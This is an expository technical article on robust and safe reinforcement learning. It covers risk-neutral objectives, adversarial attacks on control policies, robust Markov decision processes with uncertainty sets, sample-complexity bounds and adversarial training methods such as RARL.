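# Reinforcement learning that withstands adversaries or respects safety constraints

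## What ordinary reinforcement learning leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number that scores the result. It repeats this loop thousands or millions of times until its choices score well. Researchers have applied the method to board games, video games, robots and energy systems, and have used it to adjust large language models.

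Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to raise its average score. Two families of methods start from the same standard model but change the training objective. Robust reinforcement learning trains an agent to keep performing when a disturbance or an opponent works against it. Safe reinforcement learning keeps an agent within limits on harm, in some versions from the first trial onward.

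### The standard model

Ordinary reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions it can take, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An agent that relies on a camera or other sensor receives an observation of the state, which may be incomplete.

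A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks the later ones. Chance enters through the world and sometimes through the policy too, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

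$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all episodes the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the same average counted from state $s$ onward.

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is often a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Policy-gradient training runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates which small change in the parameters would raise $J$ fastest, and adjusts them in that direction: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Actions that led to better returns than usual become more probable. According to *R2L* (Farhi, 2025), many applied systems are built on two algorithms of this type, TRPO (2015) and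 PPO (2017).

The objective $J$ ranks policies only by their mean return. It does not account for the variance of the returns or any other feature of their spread, so García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the criterion risk-neutral.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot has to cross a building site. The short route earns 10 points if the robot stays upright and minus 90 if it falls, and it falls on 1% of trips. The long route always earns 8. The expected return of the short route is

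$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-90) = 9.0$$

which beats the long route by a point. The short route is therefore the ordinary optimum, and a training run that ends there has worked correctly. Yet one trip in a hundred ends with the robot on the ground, and the figure of 9.0 carries no trace of it. A route that earned exactly 9 on every trip would have the same score.

That is a problem even when the average is known exactly. In practice it must be estimated from episodes, and small samples often miss rare events. Over 100 trips on the short route, the chance of seeing no fall is about 37%, and a tester who saw none would record an average of 10. Training has the same problem, because a batch without a fall makes the short route look better than it is.

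Trained agents can fail far more rarely than the robot does. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied an agent trained to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a test of a few thousand episodes would most likely have shown no falls. They point out that it takes at least $1/\epsilon$ random episodes to be confident that a failure rate is below $\epsilon$. In their example, a car company considers a single at-fault accident to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles before it could be reasonably confident that the car was worth putting on the road. The average is the right measure in this case because it gives the accident its full weight, but random testing takes too many miles to be a practical way of estimating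 it.

Averages also hide bad episodes in systems designed with safety in mind. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms that record harm as a cost, separate from reward, and are designed to keep the average cost under a budget. On three simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25 per episode, the costliest tenth of episodes averaged between 110 and 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the mean was enough to reveal a problem. The one clear case of concealment was constrained policy optimisation on one task, where the mean cost over three training runs was 19, within the budget, but the costliest tenth of episodes averaged 139. That algorithm also barely performed the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three of the others.

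### Weaknesses that an opponent can reach

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, which weights each situation by how often it comes up. If a policy fails in only one situation in a million, the failure barely lowers the average, and training does little to remove it. But an opponent can look for that situation and bring it about every time, so the policy may lose every contest.

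Neural-network policies have many such weaknesses. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested policies trained with three algorithms on four Atari games. Slightly altered images degraded policies from all three, although two of the algorithms produced somewhat more resistant ones. Random noise is a poor test for these weaknesses. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos (2017) found deliberately computed alterations an order of magnitude more effective.

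An opponent can defeat a trained agent without tampering with anything. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used a game between two simulated humanoids, in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by playing against earlier versions of its opponent, which was meant to make it robust, and a normal blocker beat it in 47% of games. Gleave and colleagues then froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3% of the training steps the runner had received. The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and won 86% of games. A blocker that stayed limp and one that moved at random each won less than 1%, so strange behavior alone was not enough to confuse the runner.

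In sequential tasks, a wrong action also changes the state from which the agent makes its next decision, so disturbances compound over an episode. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this difference from ordinary image classification, where misreading one image does not affect the next, as a recurring theme of the field.

### Three aims that get confused

Robustness to disturbance means that the agent still performs well when its environment differs from the one it trained in, or when somebody interferes. Safety of the finished policy means that the agent stays within stated limits on harm once it is in use. Safety while learning means that it also stays within those limits during training, before it has learned what is dangerous.

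Each of these can hold without the others. A robot that falls on 1% of trips in calm weather and still on only 1% in a gale is robust, but its owner may find 1% too high. A robot that meets a strict limit on falls in calm weather may exceed it on the first windy day. A robot that never leaves its charging dock meets every limit on falls but earns no reward, so a safety result means little without the return beside it. During learning, a robot that starts with no knowledge of the site has to fall to discover that the short route is dangerous. In a simulator, a fall uses up only computing time, but on a real site it can destroy the robot. García and Fernández observe that most methods of exploration, the trying of untested actions, don't account for the risk of those actions.

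Definitions in the literature mostly separate robustness from safety, but they differ on when safety constraints must hold. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe robust reinforcement learning as dealing with uncertainty and safe reinforcement learning as dealing with explicit constraints. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) makes nearly the same division, with safety meaning the avoidance of undesirable or catastrophic outcomes and robustness meaning reliable performance under uncertainty or attack. But García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as respecting constraints during "learning and/or deployment", where Kushwaha and colleagues write "training and deployment". Under the looser "and/or" wording, a method can count as safe even if it violates the constraints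 throughout training, as long as it respects them once deployed.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects several other meanings of "safe". An agent is safe in one sense if it never enters a state that people have labelled unsafe. It is safe in another sense if it can get back to each state it visits from any other, so that its errors are reversible. A robot lying in a ditch, unharmed but unable to get up, might be safe in the first sense but would not be in the second.

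Surveys also disagree about how to classify methods under these headings. García and Fernández place worst-case methods inside safe reinforcement learning, while Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, list safe reinforcement learning among the ways of making an agent robust. It is more informative to describe a method by what it limits, at what stage, and against which disturbances.

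### What an adversary may touch

A threat model answers the question about disturbances. It states what the adversary can change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the policy. Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, sort robust methods by whether the adversary alters transition probabilities, pushes on the system with outside forces, corrupts the agent's actions or distorts its observations. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than sixty test tasks, add the reward signal. Gleave and colleagues supply the case of another player. Forces and altered transition probabilities both change where an action leads, so they can share a row:

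| What the adversary touches | What this could mean for the robot | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A camera shows the edge of the path in the wrong place | Only if the false reading changes the chosen action |
| Actions | A motor delivers less force than the policy commanded | When the altered action leads somewhere worse |
| Dynamics | Ice, wind or a heavier load changes where a step leads | At once, and through every later state |
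| Rewards | A faulty sensor scores a fall as a success | During training, while the agent still learns from rewards |
| The world, as another player | A second robot steps into the path | Through the opponent's own permitted moves |

The entries on timing follow from the model. Schott and colleagues point out that a false observation does not change the true state, so it has an effect only through the action the agent takes in response, whereas a single altered transition affects the rest of the episode. They leave out reward changes because a trained policy no longer uses the reward.

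How much the adversary may change matters as much as what it may change. For observations, the false reading $x'$ must usually satisfy $\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the true reading and $\epsilon$ is small. This limit suits an attacker who can alter the sensor's readings, but it describes a pedestrian poorly. As Gleave and colleagues note, a pedestrian cannot add noise to chosen pixels in a car's camera but can walk into the road. Adversaries also differ in what they know. An attacker with the network's parameters can compute the most damaging alteration directly, while Gleave and colleagues allowed theirs only to play against the runner and watch what it did. Resistance to one of these adversaries is little evidence of resistance to the others, and Gu, Shi and colleagues attribute part of the fragility of existing robust policies to preparing for a single type of disruption.

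### Worst cases without an enemy

Engineers use worst-case methods even for robots that face no adversary, mainly because they do not know how likely different disturbances are. Training usually takes place in a simulator, and the real machine will differ from it in friction, mass and sensor noise. Often engineers can give only a range of plausible values for these differences (an uncertainty set). Without probabilities they cannot average over the range, but they can still plan for its worst case. The task is then $\max_\pi \min_\delta J(\pi, \delta)$, which means choosing the policy $\pi$ whose return is highest under the most harmful disturbance $\delta$ in the range. Moos and colleagues call this a "game against nature", in which the opposing player's moves are disturbances of the environment.

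Inventing an adversary also helps testers find failures. Uesato and colleagues used data from earlier, clumsier versions of their humanoid agent to train a predictor of which starting positions would make it fall. Starting from the predicted positions, they found a fall after a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing.

Planning for the worst case makes a learner pessimistic. García and Fernández cite experiments from 2003 in which a worst-case learner became extremely pessimistic in a simulated cliff world. Schott and colleagues note that if the range of disturbances is wide enough, the best remaining policy is to pick actions at random, since no choice is good everywhere. If the range is too narrow, the guarantee doesn't cover disturbances outside it, and there is no mathematical rule for choosing the right range.

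### Where the two traditions come from

The worst-case approach comes largely from control engineering. From the 1980s, work on robust control included H-infinity control, a method of designing controllers that minimise a system's sensitivity to the worst disturbance. Matthias Heger brought the idea into reinforcement learning in 1994 with a worst-case version of Q-learning, a 1989 algorithm that learns the value of each action. García and Fernández reproduce his example, in which one policy has an expected return of about 311 but a worst-case return of about 44, while the other has about 310 for both. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected return, so it picks the first policy despite its much lower worst case. In 2005 Garud Iyengar published a theory of robust dynamic programming, and Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya published an early form of robust reinforcement learning.

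The safety tradition draws more on operations research, the mathematics of planning and resource allocation, where researchers developed the MDP in the 1950s. Ronald Howard and James Matheson added sensitivity to risk in 1972. Most safe reinforcement learning still uses the framework from Eitan Altman's 1999 work on constrained MDPs.

Research on adversaries and research on safety constraints began using large neural networks at about the same time. In 2017, the year of the Atari attacks, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained simulated robots against an adversary that pushed them. That same year, Joshua Achiam and colleagues published constrained policy optimisation, the algorithm that looked safe on average in Tetteh and Fleming's tests.

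## Planning for the worst plausible environment

A robust Markov decision process keeps the states, actions and rewards of the standard model but replaces its single table of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, a collection of tables that could each be the true one. In the game against nature, nature now picks the table that hurts the agent's policy most:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, P)$$

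Here $J(\pi, P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when transitions follow table $P$. Nature picks the probabilities, and ordinary luck decides the rest, so the agent still averages over good and bad episodes within the table that nature picked. (Putting a worst-case limit on cost as well gives a robust constrained MDP.)

In the two-route example, the short route is worth $10 - 100p$ if the robot falls with probability $p$, and the long route is worth a certain 8. At the nominal 1%, the short route is better because it is worth 9. Suppose the engineers are confident only that $p$ lies between 0 and 5%. In the worst case, 5%, the short route is worth only 5, so the robot should take the long one. The two routes are equal at 2%. Only the top of the range affects the decision, so the robot takes the long route whether the range is 0 to 5% or 4 to 5%, even though the first range includes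 values below 2%, where the short route is better.

### The robust Bellman equation

A task with $S$ states and $A$ actions has $A^S$ policies that always take the same action in the same state, far too many to check one by one. Ordinary planning avoids the search with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. The robust version adds a minimum:

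$$V(s) = \max_{a} \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}_{sa}} \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \right]$$

The set $\mathcal{U}_{sa}$ holds every plausible distribution over next states after action $a$ in state $s$. Robust value iteration solves the equation by repeated substitution:

1. Start with any guess for the value of every state, such as zero.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in $\mathcal{U}_{sa}$ that gives the lowest average next value under the current guess.
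3. Discount that average, add the reward, and keep the highest result across actions as the state's new value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no state's value changes by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$. Every value is then within $\epsilon$ of the correct one.
5. In each state, choose the action that came out highest.

In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves that each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 sweeps cut the error to under 1% of its starting size. The worst-case value of the final policy is within $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the best achievable.

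Step 2 is the only addition to ordinary value iteration, and it takes little computation for simple sets. For example, if each transition probability may move up or down by a fixed amount, the computer sorts the next states by value, then shifts probability from the best states to the worst until it reaches the limits. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure, whose running time grows as $n \log n$ for $n$ next states.

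### Letting nature choose separately

The procedure finds a worst distribution for each state and action separately. It gives the right answer only if the uncertainty set allows all those distributions to be combined into one transition table. An sa-rectangular set allows this because it consists of every combination of one distribution from each $\mathcal{U}_{sa}$. In an s-rectangular set, the choices for different states are still independent, but constraints may link the distributions for different actions within a state.

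Letting nature choose separately for each state-action pair can make the agent far too cautious. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the starting state has two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 point and the other to a bad state worth nothing, but it is uncertain which is which. Both states lead back to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the right action would earn 4.74. An sa-rectangular set drops the constraint that exactly one action leads to the good state, so nature can send both to the bad state. Every policy then has a worst-case value of 0, which gives the agent no basis for choosing between them, even though one of the two actions must lead to the good state.

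An s-rectangular set can keep the link between the two actions. If the first action leads to the good state with probability $p$, the second does so with probability $1-p$, and nature may choose any $p$ from 0 to 1. Choosing between the actions by coin toss now guarantees 2.37. This also shows why the best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to randomise, whereas an sa-rectangular set always has a deterministic best policy.

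If the engineers know that $p$ is exactly 0 or 1, memory helps too. The agent tosses a coin once, sees where it lands, and picks the right action from then on, which guarantees 4.29. Memory doesn't help when nature may choose $p = 0.5$, because then there is nothing to learn. So an s-rectangular set must also be convex (include every mixture of its members) for the Bellman equation to find the best policy overall.

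*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) reports that s-rectangular sets typically lead to better policies than sa-rectangular ones, for example when engineers estimate the set from data. Neither kind can link the uncertainty in one state to the uncertainty in another. If the same unknown wind blows across the whole building site, a rectangular set still allows a headwind on every leg of the robot's route, even when the legs run in opposite directions.

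Without rectangularity, the problem is much harder. Even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient solution. In Grand-Clément's proof, only one state gives a reward. The worst transitions keep the agent away from that state longest, and finding them would show whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. He also proves a converse: if the Bellman equation gives the right value for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor, the uncertainty set must be rectangular once mixtures of its members are added.

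Some non-rectangular sets may still be manageable. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the hard instances require very large sets, while practical sets often have a single overall limit and a small radius. The paper compares planning with these practical sets to packing a knapsack with a small budget, which is much easier.

### Three ways to measure distance

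Engineers usually build $\mathcal{U}_{sa}$ from all distributions within some radius of the nominal one. The measure of distance determines which errors they guard against.

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Raising the robot's chance of falling from 1% to 5% moves 0.04, whatever the outcomes are. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence depends on ratios:

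$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{s'} q(s') \log \frac{q(s')}{p(s')}$$

Here $p$ is the nominal distribution and $q$ the altered one. Raising a probability from 1% to 2% gives a KL divergence of about 0.0039, roughly twenty times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. If the nominal model gives an outcome zero probability, the divergence is infinite for any $q$ that includes it, so no distribution in a KL set includes that outcome. Distributions in total variation and Wasserstein sets can include such outcomes, as *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) notes in its definitions.

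Wasserstein distance multiplies the amount of probability moved by how far it moves. Moving probability from a dry patch of path to the puddle beside it adds little to the Wasserstein distance, while moving the same amount to the far end of the site adds a lot. This suits errors in position or speed, but somebody has to define the distance between states.

The choice of measure can reverse the decision about the routes. The calculation above treated the long route as perfectly known. Suppose instead that the engineers put a total variation radius of 0.04 around both routes, and that a fall on the long route would also score minus 90. The short route is still worth 5.0, but the long route drops to 4.08, so the short route is better, as it is at every radius below 0.5. With KL sets, the long route keeps its value of 8 because the nominal model gives it no chance of a fall, and it is better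 at any radius above about 0.0039. KL is the better choice unless falls are possible on the long route and the simulator's builders left them out.

### How many samples a robust policy needs

When the nominal probabilities are unknown, the agent has to estimate them. Most theory assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The agent draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities, and runs robust value iteration with an uncertainty set around the estimates. Researchers study how many samples the agent needs for the resulting policy's worst-case value to be within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

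In the table, $\rho$ is the radius of the set and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal model. Chi-squared divergence is also based on ratios, and penalises large ones more heavily than KL does. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms. All rows assume finitely many states and actions and a generative model. The robust rows also assume sa-rectangular sets, though the last one holds for s-rectangular sets too.

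| Problem | Samples that suffice | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$ | Discounted return |
| Total variation | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\min\{\frac{1}{\rho},\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\}$ | Discounted return |
| Chi-squared | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}\left(1+\frac{\max\{\rho,\sqrt{\rho}\}}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | Discounted return |
| KL, small radius | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$ | Discounted return; $\rho$ below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$ |
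| KL, very large radius | $\frac{SA}{p_{\min}}$ | Discounted return; $\rho \ge \log(1/p_{\min})$ |
| KL, total variation or Wasserstein, average reward | $\frac{SA\,B^2}{p_{\min}^2\epsilon^2}$ | No discounting; for KL, a limited radius and a nominal model in which the agent can travel between all lasting states |

Robustness can increase or reduce the number of samples needed for learning. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, a discount factor of 0.99, a radius of 0.1 and an error of 1 on a scale that runs to 100, the formulas give about ten billion samples for ordinary learning and one billion for a total variation set. For a chi-squared set, even the lower bound is about 100 billion. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. Under total variation, a fixed share of probability can move to the worst state from anywhere, so no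 state is much better than another and there is less variation to estimate. Under chi-squared divergence, the shape of the set depends on the nominal probabilities, and a small error in estimating them can cause a much larger error in the worst case. Needing fewer samples under total variation doesn't mean that the learner finds the ordinary optimum faster, because it is estimating different values that are closer together.

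*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves the tightest upper bound so far for KL sets and the first lower bounds that together cover every radius. At intermediate radii, the upper and lower bounds can still differ by a factor of up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ or $(1-\gamma)/p_{\min}$, whichever is larger. Rare outcomes require many samples because a KL set scales with their probabilities, which are hard to estimate. Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, nature can make any possible outcome certain. The learner then has to identify only which outcomes can happen, so the formula no longer depends on $\epsilon$. For the robot, that radius is about 4.6, and the short route is worth minus 90.

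The last row comes from Lu and colleagues, who study tasks that run indefinitely and score policies by average reward per step. $B$ is the largest long-run difference in total reward between starting in one state and starting in another.

A real robot can't request samples from arbitrary states. Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, studied a learner that must reach states by acting. They assume that every transition distribution is a mixture of $d$ unknown distributions with known weights, and that an adversary disturbs those $d$ distributions separately. After $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the average shortfall is at most of order $d^2H^2/\sqrt{K}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many episodes. The result also covers a version with no fixed set, in which the adversary may choose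 any mixture of this form but incurs a penalty for moving away from the nominal model.

### Faster algorithms

Value iteration approaches the exact answer but does not reach it. Robust policy iteration can reach it for many sa-rectangular sets. It computes the worst-case value of the current policy, switches to better actions, and repeats until nothing improves. Several 2026 papers study whether this method is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps depends on the size of the problem and not on how many digits its numbers have.

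Asadi and colleagues proved that robust MDPs can be solved in strongly polynomial time when each transition probability may change by up to a fixed amount. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) extended the result to total variation sets and proved hardness results for other $L_p$ sets. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) added Wasserstein sets. All three papers assume sa-rectangularity and a fixed discount factor, and the number of steps grows as that factor approaches 1.

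*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gave a polynomial algorithm for the wider class of sa-rectangular sets described by linear constraints, but it was not strongly polynomial because it solves linear programs as a step. Zhong and Ye proved their strongly polynomial bounds only for some kinds of set in this class. But they showed how to write every problem in the class as one linear program of manageable size, so any strongly polynomial method for linear programming would also solve these problems in strongly polynomial time at a fixed discount factor. KL sets fall outside the class because their boundaries are curved.

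Ho and colleagues sped up planning for s-rectangular sets by reducing each Bellman update to a few simple projection problems. Their algorithms ran several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers and were often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning.

These planning methods store a value for every state, which is impossible when the state is a camera image. Deep reinforcement learning usually replaces the exact minimum with a learned adversary.

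### Choosing the size of the set

One way to set the radius is to use data to choose it so that the set contains the true table with 95% probability. Then, with at least 95% probability, the robust policy's actual value is at least its computed worst-case value, because the true table can't be worse than the worst member of a set that contains it. Grand-Clément includes this guarantee as an exercise.

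If the robot makes 100 trips on the short route without falling, the data are compatible with a fall rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence, so a robust planner values the route at about 7 and takes the long way. The robot would need 149 trips without a fall to bring the upper limit below 2%. A robot that falls on 1% of trips has only a 22% chance of doing that, but five falls in 530 trips would also bring the limit below 2%.

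Larger tasks need wider sets because the sets, one for each pair of state and action, all have to contain the truth at once. With 10,000 pairs, the simplest way to guarantee this with 95% probability is to make each set contain the truth with 99.9995% probability. This is often stricter than necessary, since the policy may achieve its guaranteed value even when some sets miss the truth.

*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) notes that, for a fixed number of samples, a smaller radius gives a tighter error bound but less confidence that the bound holds. It proposes choosing the radius and the number of samples together to meet targets for both the error bound and the confidence.

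None of these rules accounts for the difference between a simulator and the real site. More simulator runs reduce the sampling error, so a radius based only on that error shrinks towards zero, but they don't correct errors in the simulator itself, such as inaccurate friction. Engineers have to use judgement or trials on the real machine to set the part of the radius that covers those errors.

If the set is too small, the guarantee fails without warning. A planner that allows for falls on up to 1.5% of trips values the short route at 8.5 and takes it, but the robot earns only 5.0 if the true rate is 5%. If the set is too large, the planner gives up reward for protection it doesn't need. A robot that allows for a 5% rate when the true rate is 1% loses one point on every trip.

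## Training against an adversary that pushes back

A walking robot has far too many states for robust value iteration. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) instead trained a second neural network to search for the worst case. The paper treated errors in a simulator as extra forces. For example, a floor with more friction than expected acts on a foot like a push against its direction of motion. An agent that copes with the most harmful pushes should also cope with unfamiliar floors and loads, and the engineers don't have to list everything that might differ.

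The method, known as RARL, is a game between the agent, called the protagonist, and an adversary. At each step both observe the state $s_t$ and act at the same time. The protagonist's policy $\mu$ picks an ordinary action $a^1_t$, the adversary's policy $\nu$ picks a force $a^2_t$, and the two together determine the next state. The protagonist receives the reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$, which makes the game zero-sum:

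$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\right]$$

The limit on the adversary's force plays the same role as the radius in a robust MDP. A limit of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and a limit that is too high lets the adversary stop the protagonist from ever doing the task.

### The loop and the 2017 experiments

Training alternates between the two players:

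1. Give both networks random parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run episodes in which both players act, and update the protagonist to raise its return. Do this for a set number of updates.
3. Freeze the protagonist. Run new episodes and update the adversary to lower that return.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue until the policies stop changing or the training budget runs out.

A frozen opponent is part of the environment, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can carry out steps 2 and 3. Pinto and colleagues used TRPO for both. The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist trained against a fixed adversary could learn to counter only that adversary's behavior.

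"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" tests its method, RARL, on five simulated control tasks. The adversary could push at points chosen for each task: the middle of a pendulum balanced on a cart, the torso and feet of a two-legged "half-cheetah", the centre of a swimmer, the foot of a one-legged hopper, and both feet of a walker. For each task, the paper compares 50 RARL policies, trained from different random starts, with policies that TRPO trained without an adversary.

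With no disturbance, the best RARL policy beat the best baseline policy on the half-cheetah (5,444 to 5,093) and the walker (5,854 to 5,418). It was very slightly behind on the swimmer and the hopper, and both methods got the maximum of 1,000 on the pendulum. To test the policies under attack, Pinto and colleagues froze each one and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies kept more of their return, but they had the advantage of having trained against the same kind of adversary. The tests with changed mass and friction are better evidence for the original idea because no adversary pushed the robots. RARL policies held up better when the torso was heavier or lighter than in training, and the baseline's return fell sharply when friction changed. For the hopper and half-cheetah, RARL was also ahead under most combinations of the two changes.

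The pendulum adversary learned to push in the direction of motion when the cart was moving fast with the pole upright. A designer might have missed this strategy. Pushing the other way would have done less harm, because the protagonist could simply have slowed the cart.

### Why training can fail to settle

Suppose the protagonist controls a single number $x$, the adversary controls $y$, and the protagonist's return is $f(x,y) = xy$. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where neither can gain by moving alone. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the updates are

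$$x \leftarrow x + 0.1\,y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 0.1\,x$$

Each step multiplies $x^2 + y^2$ by exactly 1.01, so the players move about 0.5% further from equilibrium, and the distance doubles in about 140 steps. If they alternate, so that $y$ responds to the new $x$, they circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and never get closer to it. Taking more steps per turn doesn't help either, and if each player takes more than 20 before the other moves, the alternating players also move away from equilibrium.

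Neural networks make the game much more complicated than this, but the same problem appears in fairly simple systems. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, cite earlier work in which RARL was unstable even in linear-quadratic control, one of the simplest standard problems in control engineering. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (2022) attributes the problem partly to the critic, the network that estimates future returns. In RARL, the protagonist's critic does not take the adversary's choice as an input, so its estimates become outdated whenever the adversary changes. The paper's algorithm, M2TD3, also optimizes for the worst case but gives the critic the simulator's settings as an input.

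A strong adversary can also ruin training without any circling. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports three kinds of failure in training a simulated car this way. Some protagonists became too cautious to drive well. Some failed so often early on that they never recovered. Others learned to handle the largest disturbance but did poorly against the rest, because the largest was almost always the most harmful and the adversary used it constantly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a simulated walker, which spent much of its training close to the ground and barely moving, where it had little to learn.

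### Anticipating the adversary

One remedy changes how the protagonist learns. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, point out that engineers choose a policy first and the world disturbs it afterwards. That is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The leader should therefore ask how its return will change once the follower has reacted. If $\theta$ stands for the protagonist's parameters, $\psi$ for the adversary's, and $r^*(\theta)$ for the adversary's best response, the protagonist follows

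$$\frac{d f}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} + \frac{d r^*(\theta)}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \psi}$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term. The second term can stop the spiral in the $xy$ game. The formula for $r^*$ would divide by zero in this game, so the algorithm needs a small stabilising constant, which Huang and colleagues include anyway. With that constant set to 1, the protagonist's update becomes $x \leftarrow x + 0.1(y - x)$, and the players' distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 4.6% per step on average.

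The method assumes that the adversary responds optimally and that its best response changes smoothly with the protagonist's policy. Even then, the guarantee is local, so training may settle on a solution that is only better than nearby ones. The method also requires a lot of computation, because the second term needs second derivatives, and the computation for these grows with the square of the number of policy parameters.

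Huang and colleagues also changed the adversary's goal. Their adversary gets a higher reward for environments where the protagonist does badly but a separately trained "oracle" agent does well, which discourages it from making the task impossible. In a highway-merging task, an ordinary zero-sum adversary controlling another car learned within about 20 iterations to block the main lane, so the protagonist could only drive to the end of the ramp and hit it. Against the modified adversary, the protagonist learned to merge and then move straight to the far lane, out of the other car's way. The highway experiment changed both the goal and the leader's update, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In a lunar-lander task with delayed controls, they kept the goal fixed and varied only the update, and the Stackelberg version still trained more steadily.

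### Weakening the adversary

Other remedies keep ordinary gradient steps and make the opponent easier to learn from. Reddi and colleagues start with an adversary that acts at random and gradually make it more rational. In state $s$, it picks force $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-J(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $J(s,a)$ is the protagonist's expected return after that force and $\alpha$ is a temperature. A very high temperature gives random forces, and a temperature near zero gives the RARL adversary. Their algorithm, QARL, lowers the temperature as fast as it can while keeping the protagonist's return above a set threshold. This assumes someone can choose a sensible threshold and that skills learned against a weak opponent carry over to a strong one.

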